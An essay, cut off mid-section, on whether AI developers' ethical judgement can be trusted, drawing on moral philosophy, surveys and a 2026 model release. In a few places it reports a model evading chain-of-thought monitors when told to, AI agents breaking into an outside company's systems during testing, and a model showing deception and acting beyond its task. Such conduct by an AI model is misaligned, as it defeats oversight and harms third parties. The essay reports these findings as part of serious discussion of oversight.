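# Can AI Developers' Ethical Competence Be Assured? Professional Ethics, Internal Review and the Case for External Oversight

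## What would it take to be sure that AI developers judge ethical questions well?

AI developers are the companies that train artificial intelligence models and the people who work on those models there. They make decisions that are partly technical and partly ethical, including what to build, how much risk to accept, when to release a system and how it should treat people. Companies mostly make these decisions themselves, under policies they write. Whether anyone else has good reason to trust the results is a question of professional ethics and regulation. Societies have faced similar questions about doctors, nuclear operators, aircraft makers and banks.

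### One release, several ethical judgements

Two days before releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The threshold is part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which Fortune (2026) describes as an internal policy on the precautions that different risks call for. Under that policy, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

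That conclusion contains a judgement about acceptable risk. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore failed to refuse about one attempt in twelve, and other safeguards, such as classifiers that look for abuse, would have to catch those. No calculation settles whether one in twelve is low enough. It depends on how bad a successful attack would be, how much the model helps people who defend computer systems, and what another month of work would have achieved.

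People who are not OpenAI's customers also bear the risk. If someone misused Astra against a hospital with old software, the hospital would suffer even if it had never bought anything from OpenAI. The safeguards burden other people too. OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long-running tasks with no obvious link to security. At first, only a small group of testers would get the model's advanced cyber abilities.

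OpenAI also had to decide what to disclose. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, included the unwelcome finding that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and that, when testers told it to evade the monitors that read its written reasoning, it sometimes succeeded. But more openness is not always better. Astra had found two unknown security flaws during testing, and OpenAI was reporting them to the software's maintainers, who could repair them before attackers learned the details.

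The last judgement is about whose values the system follows. OpenAI decides which user requests Astra refuses, and the model refuses more from accounts that the company rates as higher risk. In November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that, as a general principle, AI should "maximize human empowerment". Many people would agree, but others who use the same models would put equality, the relief of suffering or a religious duty first.

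### Four components of ethical competence

The psychologist James Rest divided moral behaviour into four components, usually called moral sensitivity, moral judgement, moral motivation and moral character. Ethical competence can then be defined as noticing an ethical question, judging it well, wanting to act on that judgement and being able to do so. Rest did not intend the components as a fixed sequence, and strength in one does not guarantee strength in another. For example, someone may reason well about ethical problems but be slow to notice them.

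The Astra decision offers room for each component to fail while the other three hold. (The failures that follow are invented, to show the mechanism. They are not findings about OpenAI.)

A team fails to notice an ethical question when it treats the refusal rate only as an engineering score to raise and never asks who is affected by the attempts that the model does not refuse. Internal tests can also affect outsiders, which is easy to miss because the tests look like the company's private business. In an incident before Astra's release, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation.

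People can misjudge an ethical question even when everyone involved has recognized it. Much of OpenAI's safety overview compares Astra with the previous model, Sol, and Astra mostly does better. A decision-maker could conclude from being safer than Sol that Astra is safe enough, but that does not follow, because Astra can also do far more damage when a safeguard fails.

A manager might know that a launch ought to wait and approve it anyway, because a delay would mean losing a bonus or a customer. This manager's reasoning is sound but their motivation is weak, so a seminar on ethics would tell them what they already believe.

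Carrying out an ethical decision takes persistence, practical skill and the power to act. OpenAI reported that after the Hugging Face incident it had paused certain frontier training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer. Such a pause works only if somebody knows which runs are dangerous, has the authority to stop them and can tell whether they have stopped. A company could decide in good faith to pause training and have nobody who meets any of these conditions.

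### An engineer, a chief executive and a company

So far "developer" has covered anyone from a junior programmer to a corporation, and they need different things to act well. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) distinguish several kinds of responsibility. A person may have the capacity for ethical reasoning, a role with particular functions, or the authority to answer for others and for an organisation, and people often have one of these without the others.

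An engineer who builds a misuse classifier needs to notice and report when its errors affect people unfairly. But the engineer usually has no say over the release date and may never see the other test results. A chief executive has that authority but relies on summaries, which can leave out a crucial doubt. A large part of a chief executive's ethical competence is therefore making it safe and normal for people to report bad news.

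A company's competence, unlike an individual's, lies in its procedures, which determine who must look at a result before launch, what happens when two teams disagree, and whether a failed test stops anything. Conscientious staff can work in a company that decides badly if each of them sees only part of the problem and nobody has the job of putting the parts together. A sound procedure can also prevent a careless individual from causing a bad decision. Evidence about the staff's character is therefore only partial evidence about the company's competence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a parallel point about safety in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions, because testing a single model can lead to a wrong conclusion about the company's risks.

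### What counts as assurance

Assurance means justified confidence in a claim, based on evidence that someone other than the claimant can check. Brundage and colleagues want even people who strongly distrust AI companies to be able to have such confidence.

Sincerity is not enough to meet that standard. Even if everyone at OpenAI honestly believes the safeguards are adequate, outsiders see only a statement, and a careless company would have published much the same one. In probability theory, evidence should multiply the odds on a claim by the chance of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a reader gives even odds that a company judges well. If 95% of companies with good judgement would issue a reassuring safety report, and 80% of those with bad judgement would too, the reader should go from 50% to about 54% after seeing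 the report. If 90% of the good companies and 30% of the bad ones would pass an outside examination, the same reader should go from 50% to 75% after seeing a company pass. The percentages are made up, but a company with bad judgement really would find it harder to fake its way through the examination than to issue a reassuring report.

By the same reasoning, OpenAI's admission about monitoring deserves more weight than its praise of Astra, because a company that cared only about appearances would be less likely to publish it. Readers still depend on OpenAI's account of how the tests were run and what else they showed.

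A good record is better evidence than a sincere statement, but it is weak evidence about rare disasters. Even if releases were alike and independent of one another, twenty without a catastrophe would not rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, a chance of catastrophe as high as about 14% per release. Releases also differ. Astra was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level, so the company had no record with models of that kind.

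The rules behind a record also change. In August 2026, OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after Astra had come near the critical threshold, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Its rival Anthropic had once committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them, but dropped that commitment in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Either change may have been wise, but outsiders can rely on a promise less than its wording suggests when the company that made it can rewrite it.

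Assurance comes in degrees, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit gives. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest, the auditor could rule out deception serious enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level and think the top two are not yet feasible.

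Their scheme covers safety and security, where an auditor can often check a claim against the facts. Ethical judgement is harder to audit because there are no agreed answers to check it against, and philosophers dispute whether moral expertise exists. An auditor could confirm that the 91.5% figure is accurate but would have no special authority on whether it was good enough.

However, each of Rest's components of ethical competence leaves evidence. Dated records would show whether staff raised a problem before it caused harm or only afterwards. Written reasons let critics test a judgement, even one on which reasonable people differ. Decisions that cost the company money are some evidence of motivation, and an inspector can check whether a promised safeguard is running. This evidence would not prove that a company judges well, but it would give sceptics something to examine besides the company's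 word.

### Competence, incentives and standing

People may demand such evidence because of any of three doubts. The first is that developers may judge badly, which is a doubt about competence in the everyday sense of noticing, judging and practical ability. The second is that they may judge well but have incentives not to act on their judgment, which is a doubt about motivation. The third is that they may lack the standing, or right, to decide for other people, however well they judge. Rest's model does not cover standing, since a person could be strong in all four of its components and still have no right to make the decision.

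Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a developer's decision reflects its competence or its incentives. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some model work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were preparing for expected stock market listings. They may have faced different risks or read similar evidence differently, or one of them may have felt more pressure to avoid a delay. Outsiders cannot tell which from the companies' announcements.

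The question of who has standing to make these judgments arose a few weeks later, when OpenAI cancelled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company had found high levels of deception and a tendency to go beyond the task without checking back. OpenAI apparently noticed the problem, judged it serious and gave up a planned launch. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave the company credit for that but objected that a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

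Douglas and colleagues supply the theory behind this kind of objection. For any risk, they ask who decides on it, who is exposed to it and who benefits. People who are exposed to a risk but have no say in it depend on the decision-maker and are at risk of domination, which in republican political theory means living under another's unchecked power. Douglas and colleagues hold that decision-makers keep this dependence from becoming domination by meeting their responsibilities to the people affected. Many republican theorists think people also need a check that the decision-maker cannot remove. In their view, even a kind master dominates people, because he can stop being kind whenever he likes.

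The argument from standing can be read as leaving companies free to make most decisions about their products, but denying them the final decision on how much danger they may create for people who never agreed to it. This reading answers the objection that every manufacturer imposes risks on strangers. Carmakers, for example, don't consult pedestrians, but they work within limits that legislatures set and courts enforce, and pedestrians can vote.

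A remedy for one of these doubts can leave the others unresolved. Ethics training might sharpen an engineer's judgement but would not remove the pressure of an upcoming stock market listing. Heavy fines for harm would give a company reason to be careful, but they would not deter a company that fails to see the danger. A referendum on whether to release Astra would answer the complaint about standing, but voters might understand the model far less well than OpenAI's staff do.

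### From self-assessment to the courts

Checks on a developer differ in who picks the checker and in what the checker can do about a bad finding.

| Check | Who picks the checker | Power over a bad decision |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Nobody: the people who decide also check | They can change their minds |
| Internal review, such as a safety team or ethics board | The company, which also pays and can dismiss the reviewers | Advice, or a veto that management can withdraw |
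| Outside assessors whom the company invites | The company | Criticism, in public if the terms allow it |
| Paid third-party auditor | Usually the company, sometimes from an approved list | A qualified or negative report |
| Regulator | The state | Whatever the law grants, from demands for documents to a ban |
| Court | The state, once someone brings a case | Binding orders and damages, mostly after the harm |

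Several of these played some part in the Astra releases. OpenAI made the decision under the Preparedness Framework internally. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the launch, has sections on evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, a private safety lab. In November OpenAI went further and began hosting assessors from Apollo and three other organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. In August OpenAI "voluntarily informed" the American government that Astra would be late, a White House official told Axios. Because this was voluntary, OpenAI could have chosen not to tell the government. Agreements such as the White House accord of September 2026 raise the same issue of what happens when a company stops cooperating.

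Reviewers further from the company are more independent, but they usually know less and act more slowly. An internal safety team can read the training logs the same afternoon, but its members are paid by the company whose launch they might delay. An outside auditor has other clients and a reputation to protect, but wants its contract renewed. A regulator, unlike either of them, can have a public mandate to set limits for everyone, but it may know less than the engineers it questions, or come to serve the industry it oversees (known as regulatory capture). Courts are hard for a company to ignore, but they mostly rule after the damage is done, which is tolerable only if money can repair it.

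## Does technical skill bring ethical judgement with it?

The people who build frontier AI models are very good at a difficult job, and it is tempting to extend that trust to the decisions around the job. Someone who understands a model better than almost anyone else seems a natural person to ask whether the public should have it. The argument against this inference has four steps:

1. People are experts on a question only if they have enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it.
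2. Questions such as whether to release a model depend on evidence and skills from several fields, including security, economics, law and ethics as well as machine learning.
3. Working in machine learning does not supply the evidence from those other fields, and skill in one field often fails to carry over to another.
4. So a developer's technical record is not, by itself, a good reason to trust the developer's answers to such questions.

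This conclusion is modest. Many developers may judge very well, but their engineering is not what shows it.

### Experts outside their field

Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry and one for campaigning against nuclear weapons, and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the idea and found no such effect. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses Pauling as an example of an expert who passes judgement in a field where he lacks competence.

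Trespassing, in which experts judge questions outside their field, is easier to spot when a chemist prescribes vitamins than when a question needs evidence or skills from two or more fields. Ballantyne calls the latter hybridized questions. Whether OpenAI should release GPT-6 Astra was a hybridized question. A security engineer could estimate how often the safeguards would fail, but a hospital manager would know better how long a ward can cope without its computers, and neither has special training in weighing one group's losses against another's gains. Ballantyne thinks experts who realise they are answering a hybridized question should either acquire the missing expertise or become less confident, unless they have a good defence for trespassing.

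A developer might defend ignoring moral philosophy on the grounds that it is only opinion and has nothing to offer. People are right to dismiss astrology in a similar way, but it takes some knowledge of a field to establish that it is worthless, and outsiders tend to judge too quickly. Ballantyne, who works on the theory of knowledge, reports that many philosophers from other specialities have told him that one of its best-known problems is a waste of time.

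Experts may also mistakenly believe that their own evidence settles the matter. OpenAI and Anthropic are both well informed about AI, yet in August 2026 they came to different conclusions about whether they needed to slow down.

Developers' most likely defence is that clear thinking carries over from one subject to another. Psychologists call this transfer and have studied it for more than a century. In a 1908 experiment, repeated in 1941, boys shot at an underwater target. Those who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters moved the target to a new depth. Transfer does happen, at least when the new task shares the structure of the old one. It often fails when the tasks are less alike, and sometimes even when they look alike. Brazilian children who calculated correctly while selling corn in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school.

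People also apply skills where those skills don't fit. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number. One child who had answered 36 explained that you add in problems like this.

None of these experiments involved AI developers, and they suggest different answers for different parts of a developer's job. An engineer who has spent years making software reliable will probably be good at seeing how a safeguard could break. Deciding whether a company should collect data on its customers' race to check that a product treats races equally is much less like debugging. A team that responds to an ethical question by optimising the most readily available number, such as a refusal rate, may be making the same mistake as the children in the captain problem.

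Developers' confidence is a poor guide to whether their skills have transferred. Ballantyne appeals to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people who know little about a subject tend not to realise how little they know. Critics think part of this effect is a statistical artefact, but his argument does not depend on it, because a good record in one field is not a record in another. Ballantyne suggests, for example, that we should ask a classical pianist who claims to play jazz to play some.

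Mittelsteadt (2023), in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, describes a case from government. The US Congress wanted a study of a national computing resource for AI researchers who could not afford the hardware, and required the 12 leaders of the task force conducting it to be technical experts. But whether the cost of computing keeps newcomers out of AI is a question for economists. The task force's 104-page report contained detailed plans for running the resource and two paragraphs on the problem the resource was meant to solve. Mittelsteadt, himself a computer scientist, thinks that problem mostly did not exist. He may be wrong, and a body asked to design something will naturally write mostly about design. Still, the experts do seem to have spent their effort on the part of the question they knew how to answer.

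The charge of trespassing is also open to abuse. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. A profession could claim a question as its own and dismiss every critic as a trespasser, and AI developers could do this as easily as philosophers. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* says that an expert on viruses typically cannot tell whether a lockdown does more good than harm, but adds that laypeople who try to work out which expert to believe are doing something very like trespassing themselves.

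Ballantyne suspects that most important questions require experts to make judgements outside their own field, which he calls trespassing, and suggests that they should never do so alone. An expert who works with people from the other relevant fields and lets them test the answer has better grounds for confidence than one who doesn't.

### What the builders know

The developers' best reply is that nobody else can foresee what their systems will do. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told NBC in May 2023 that people outside the industry could not understand what was possible, and that nobody in government could get the rules right. He wanted the industry to get them roughly right before the government added a regulatory structure.

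Ethical judgement depends on facts. Someone who does not know that Astra can find unknown security flaws cannot sensibly weigh the risk of releasing it, however wise they are about risk in general. Cholbi (2018) similarly argues in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* that an expert in the ethics of dying needs at least a rudimentary knowledge of which treatments prolong life, and that ignorance of such facts can disqualify someone as a moral expert. He also allows that moral expertise may cover only one domain, such as war or corporate accounting. On this view, a developer could become a moral expert on AI in particular, but would need moral as well as technical knowledge.

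It is less clear how much technical knowledge helps in predicting an invention's effects on society. *Against Conflating Expertise*, a forum post, compares trusting AI developers on this subject with asking a master mechanic of Gutenberg's time to predict the effects of printing. A commenter asked for other cases where outsiders foresaw an invention's consequences better than its inventors did. The examples given in reply were the internet and nuclear weapons, which the commenter found hard to believe.

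The history of nuclear weapons gives good reason to doubt that technical skill brings ethical judgement with it. In June 1945 a committee of scientists on the American bomb project, under James Franck, advised against a surprise attack on Japan. It also predicted a nuclear arms race, partly because its members knew that the basic physics would not stay secret. That same month four other physicists on the project, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, reported that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. Both groups were experts on the bomb, yet they disagreed about whether to drop it on a city. Oppenheimer's group added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems that the bomb created.

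Technical knowledge can be necessary for a good decision without being sufficient, and not everyone involved in the decision needs to have it. A judge can rule on a collapsed bridge after hearing from engineers, if the engineers tell the court what they know. Schmidt's argument gives outsiders a strong reason to listen to developers, and to worry when developers have a reason to keep quiet. It would not justify leaving the decision to developers unless they were unable to explain the relevant facts to anyone else.

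### Is anyone an expert in ethics?

A company whose developers lack ethical expertise might try to hire people who have it, but this assumes that such people exist. When Peter Singer published *Moral Experts* (1972), leading philosophers tended to say that nobody had ethical expertise, including themselves. One of them, Gilbert Ryle, had argued that knowing right from wrong is a matter of caring about it, so being honest does not make someone an expert in anything.

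Singer replied that honesty is simple only until it conflicts with something else, as when a rich man overpays you and you could either tell him or give the money to famine relief. To decide, you need to gather information, work out which of it matters, combine it with your moral views and guard against your own wishes. Someone wondering whether to eat meat, for example, probably likes meat. This is all hard, so someone who knows the concepts and arguments and has plenty of time should reach a soundly based conclusion more often than someone who doesn't. By that standard, a manager in the week of a product launch is badly placed to make ethical judgements, with little time and a strong interest in one of the answers.

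Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, defends the same view with a less threatening argument. Most of us expect to judge a hard moral question better after a month of reading and discussion, and in that sense our future selves are our superiors on that question. Moral philosophers have already spent that month, and usually years, and they also know the literature and have colleagues who attack their mistakes. The argument's weak point is that clever people can use extra time to build better excuses. Lohmar accepts that philosophers have biases but thinks that arguing with one another keeps these in check. That may be true in a seminar, but a philosopher on a company's payroll may have fewer colleagues who want to prove the company wrong.

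Most philosophers side with Singer and Lohmar. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe moral expertise exists and think philosophical training helps people acquire it. However, the respondents were judging their own profession. Leiter Reports (2021), in *An empirical study of philosophers' views about "moral expertise"*, noted that moral philosophers, and those who give public advice, rate philosophers' moral judgement higher than analytic philosophers do, and called such assessments "rather self-serving".

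Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, argues that philosophers lack moral expertise because moral theories ultimately rest on common-sense morality, which ordinary people already know and live by. If a theory implied that torture was fine, we would count it as refuted, and refuting it would take no philosophical training. He rejects the more usual arguments that philosophers disagree too much or that morality is too subjective. Archard concedes that philosophers may be better at working out a full and consistent set of judgements, but thinks they should still not want others to defer to them, because people ought to govern their own lives and run their societies democratically. One can accept his premise about common-sense morality without accepting his conclusion, since mathematics also starts from things everyone can see, and some people get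 much further from there than others. Lohmar notes that at least one other philosopher has rejected Archard's argument.

Even if moral experts exist, a company or government would still have to identify them, a difficulty philosophers call the credentials problem. Cholbi points out that people who defer to an expert admit they cannot fully evaluate the evidence themselves. They have to rely on signs that the expert is reliable. Anyone can compare a weather forecaster's predictions with the weather, but the only way to check a moral adviser's advice is to make another moral judgement, and a person who could do that reliably would not have needed the adviser.

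The problem is serious, but a layperson can still check whether an adviser got the facts right, considered the people affected, answered the obvious objections and had money at stake. These checks catch bad reasoning more reliably than they identify good reasoning. Credentials help somewhat. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that judges and jurors can often use credentials and track record to recognise when a witness is testifying outside their expertise, and that it isn't enough for witnesses to mention that they are no longer speaking as experts. But moral advisers have trouble producing a track record.

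In *Uses and Abuses of AI Ethics*, Frank and Klincewicz say they think people with doctoral-level training in moral philosophy, published work in the field and sufficient knowledge of AI are best placed to do AI ethics. Without some standard like this, they argue, anyone can be called an AI ethicist, and a company can give the title to a public relations expert. It can also go "ethics shopping", choosing among experts until it finds an opinion that suits its plans. But they acknowledge that their standard could exclude people who know what a system does because it has been used on them, and that over 80% of those who earn philosophy doctorates in the United States are white. For example, a parent whose son was stopped by police because of a faulty prediction may notice something that a well-read philosopher has missed.

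### How ethics professors behave

Even someone with expert moral judgement might not act on it. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), surveying 198 professors of ethics, 208 philosophers who worked on other subjects and 167 professors from other departments. The survey asked what they thought was right and what they did on matters including voting, eating meat, giving to charity, donating blood and keeping in touch with their mothers. Where they could, Schwitzgebel and Rust also checked behaviour directly, for instance by looking up voting records and by sending the professors emails that appeared to come from students, to see who replied.

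Ethicists held stricter views on some of these questions. Sixty per cent of them rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, against 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists reported eating such meat at their last evening meal, against 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the rest, differences small enough to be due to chance. Ethicists did not behave clearly better than both of the other groups on any of the issues, and they did not live up to their own views more consistently. Of the three groups, ethicists showed the strongest link between opinion and behaviour on voting but the weakest on charity.

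The study compares people who had already chosen their careers, so it cannot show whether studying ethics changes anyone. Experiments on training can test that better. Perhaps people who find it hard to be good are drawn to the subject, and would behave worse without it. The behaviour studied was also mostly private and low-stakes, such as replying to a student, which is not much like opposing a product launch.

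Still, the study matters to companies that hire philosophers, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind do. In terms of James Rest's four components, the ethicists seemed to notice more, or at least to judge more strictly, but this did not reliably affect their motivation or conduct. A company that hires a philosopher may therefore get better arguments. Whether it acts on them depends on who can delay a launch and what they risk by doing so. Employing a philosopher is not good evidence that a company behaves well, since expertise in ethics does not reliably predict even the philosopher's own behaviour.

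### Being right and being in charge

Even if a company employed the best moral judges in the world, and they acted on their judgement, it would not follow that others must do as they say. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund calls the step from knowing best to having a right to rule the expert/boss fallacy, and asks anyone who takes it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The argument needs a further premise, that those who know best may rule.

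Estlund rejects that premise without denying that some people know better than others. He holds that nobody may have power over other people without a justification that every reasonable point of view among them could accept, and reasonable people will dispute any choice of who counts as wise. Someone might object, for example, that the best-educated citizens share the blind spots of their class, and that these do more harm than their education does good. Experts cannot overrule a reasonable objection like this, even an unproven one, just by citing their expertise.

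Estlund is writing about governments, which give orders, so his argument does not apply directly to a company that releases a model. It still bears on the doubt about standing, because careful study does not show what entitles a company to take risks on strangers' behalf.

Developers might also appeal to a plane crash example elsewhere in Estlund's book, though the comparison with AI is strained. In the example, a flight attendant who is trying to help the injured tells an unhurt passenger to do as she says. The passenger never agreed to obey her, but it would be wrong to refuse, and Estlund thinks this is enough to give her authority. A developer could argue that AI is such an emergency and that the people who understand it must take charge. But after the crash there is one flight attendant, everyone can see what needs doing, and her authority ends within the hour. In AI, several competing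 companies disagree about what is safe, and there has been time to set up some other arrangement.

Some company leaders have said that they lack this authority. In 2016 Sam Altman told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for large parts of the world to elect representatives to a governance board. He explained that if he were not involved, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. Ten years later, OpenAI decided to release Astra under its own Preparedness Framework. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies". Asked who had elected him and Altman, he said that no one had.

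Executives rarely admit such things, and both men deserve some credit for doing so. But the admissions required little sacrifice, since both have kept making the decisions. The usual defence for continuing is that less careful companies would lead if careful ones stopped. That may be true, but it is a claim about results. The world could be better off with Anthropic in the lead, and Amodei's answer to the interviewer would still stand.

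### What developers notice, and what stops them

So far the argument has been about what developers could know. *The ethical wisdom of AI developers* (Griffin, Green and Welie, 2024) provides some evidence about what they do. In 2022 Griffin interviewed 40 people around the world who worked on AI systems, in industries from health care to farming, for about 45 minutes each. To protect them from their employers, she promised them anonymity and mostly talked to them outside working hours.

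Most of the developers knew of ethical issues in their field. Three knew of no ethical debates and five had only a vague idea, but 22 could name specific issues, usually bias in data, and ten discussed several in some depth. Twenty-seven said that at some point in the past five years they had not known the right thing to do. Yet Griffin and colleagues report that the developers very often saw their own choices as purely technical. It is easier to know that biased data is a problem than to notice an ethical decision while choosing what a model should optimise.

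When they did notice a problem, they mostly asked each other. Fifteen had gone or would go to trusted colleagues, and 11 to management. Nine said there was nowhere to go, four had access to experts, and one would have asked the community that the system affected. Nobody had consulted a code of ethics. Colleagues are a sensible place to start, but if nobody on the team has any training in ethics, asking them brings only more opinions from the same field, which is close to the opposite of the collaboration that Ballantyne recommends.

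One developer had worked on a model that set credit limits for bank customers who had never borrowed before. Because these customers had no credit history, the model used demographic data, and it set much lower limits for women than for men. The developer correctly judged this to be a problem and told the boss, who said, "it is what it is", and nothing happened.

The most common obstacle was incentives. Some developers described a race to release products in which people asked only whether something was legal. One had been fairly sure what an ethical problem required, but the company had made commitments to customers, so the task became making the product look good on paper and releasing it on time. Another said that nobody takes an ethical concern seriously without proof, but getting proof requires access to data that the company controls. Fatigue was also an obstacle. One machine-learning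 engineer said it is hard to think about ethics after struggling for six hours to get a software package to run.

Seventeen of the 40 developers told Griffin that they could pause a project or withdraw part of a product while someone investigated a possible harm. Thirteen could only raise the matter with a manager, and seven said that they had no such power. Four developers had known what was right but were prevented from doing it, and three of them left their team or company. Leaving was honourable, but it meant fewer people there would object.

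Griffin and colleagues conclude that developers want to act well but lack the skill, because their education does not prepare them for the ethical part of their work. Their interviews suggest that education is only part of the problem, since a different boss would have helped the developer at the bank more than a course in ethics. The sample is also limited, because the participants volunteered to talk about ethics and other developers may well notice fewer ethical problems. Only seven of the 40 worked in the technology industry, and all the interviews took place before ChatGPT came out, so they cannot show what it is like to work at OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026.

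Even developers who raise an ethical concern may have to express it in numbers to be taken seriously. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, interviewed 75 people in and around the technology industry and found that some ethics work had gained legitimacy by drawing on the authority of numbers and automation. Someone who can show a measured gap between error rates is more likely to be heard than someone who knows from experience that a system humiliates people. If that is typical, companies will be better at noticing harms that their engineers can already measure than those they cannot.

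### Differences in values and differences in forecasts

If developers wanted the same things as everyone else, it might matter less that nobody had chosen them. Surveys suggest that developers differ from the public, but it is often unclear what they differ about. Two people can disagree about releasing a model because they care about different things or because they expect different outcomes.

Suppose a release would bring some benefit but carry a probability *p* of a disaster that a person considers *w* times as bad as the benefit is good. On a simple weighing of costs and benefits, that person should favour the release if *p* × *w* is less than 1. An engineer who puts *p* at 1 in 1,000 and *w* at 500 gets 0.5 and says yes. A nurse who accepts the engineer's probability but puts *w* at 2,000 gets 2 and says no. A teacher who shares the engineer's values but puts *p* at 1 in 250 also gets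 2 and says no. The nurse and the teacher would give the same answer in a survey. Better safety tests might change the teacher's mind, but they would not resolve the nurse's objection, which is about how bad the disaster would be.

The survey that comes closest to measuring values is *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2022). They asked 743 people, chosen to represent the US population, and 175 AI practitioners how important they found values such as fairness, privacy and safety in AI systems. The practitioners rated such values as less important overall than the public did, and they ranked different ones highest. But the ratings don't measure values alone, because a practitioner might rate safety lower if she thinks the systems in question are already safe.

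More recent surveys mix the two kinds of question. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI with 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe, in 2025. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) compared about 1,000 authors of AI research with more than 5,000 American adults. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and the American public whether AI will ever have experiences of its own, and how people should treat it if so.

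| Question | People who work on AI | Public | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should be free to train AI on public data without the copyright holders' consent | 31% in favour | 4% in favour | Loakman and Lin |
| AI's effect on society is negative now | 46% | 83% | Loakman and Lin |
| AI's effect on society will be negative in future | 51% | 77% | Loakman and Lin |
| AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% | Pew |
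| The government will probably not go far enough in regulating AI | 56% | 58% | Pew |
| Chance that AI with subjective experience exists by 2034 (median answer) | 25% | 30% | *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* |

The split on the copyright question may partly reflect a difference in values. Loakman and Lin also see a possible conflict of interest, because free data helps practitioners build products and advance their careers, while many other people fear that those products will replace them. Practitioners' answers may also rest on a forecast that asking for permission would give the lead to companies in countries with laxer laws. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Its samples are also weak, because Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a website where people exchange survey answers. The gap between 31% and 4% is too large to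 be due to chance, but the figures may not hold for developers or the public in general.

In the Pew results, experts were over three times as likely as the public to expect AI to be good for the country, which is mainly a difference in forecasts. The two groups hardly differed on regulation. People who build AI can therefore be much more hopeful about it than the public and still want more government oversight. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* partly reverses this pattern. Its two groups gave similar odds for 2034, but people within each group disagreed about whether anyone should create AI systems with subjective experience and what protection those systems should have.

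It is usually sensible to trust experts' forecasts of what a model will be able to do next year. Forecasts about society are only partly technical, and experts' optimism about them may have sources other than knowledge. People who expect AI to do good are more likely to go into the field, and those who stay in it are often well paid. Pew also found that 63% of the men among its experts expected AI to be good for the country, compared with only 36% of the women. Both groups had published research on AI, so technical knowledge alone is unlikely to explain why so many of the men were hopeful.

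## Do codes of ethics, training and licences change what professionals do?

Doctors study ethics, work under a code and can lose their licence for breaking it, so patients do not have to trust that a skilled surgeon also has good judgement. Most software developers, including those who build AI, need no licence, though their professional bodies publish codes and many have taken an ethics course. If such measures change what people do at work, knowing that a company's staff have gone through them gives outsiders some evidence about how the company will behave. If not, a code is little better as evidence than a reassuring safety report, which good and bad companies would both publish.

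### An experiment with the ACM code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest professional bodies in computing, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and last updated it in 2018. ACM members agree, among other things, to avoid harm, be honest and respect privacy. The ACM intends the code to be a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether the code affects those decisions.

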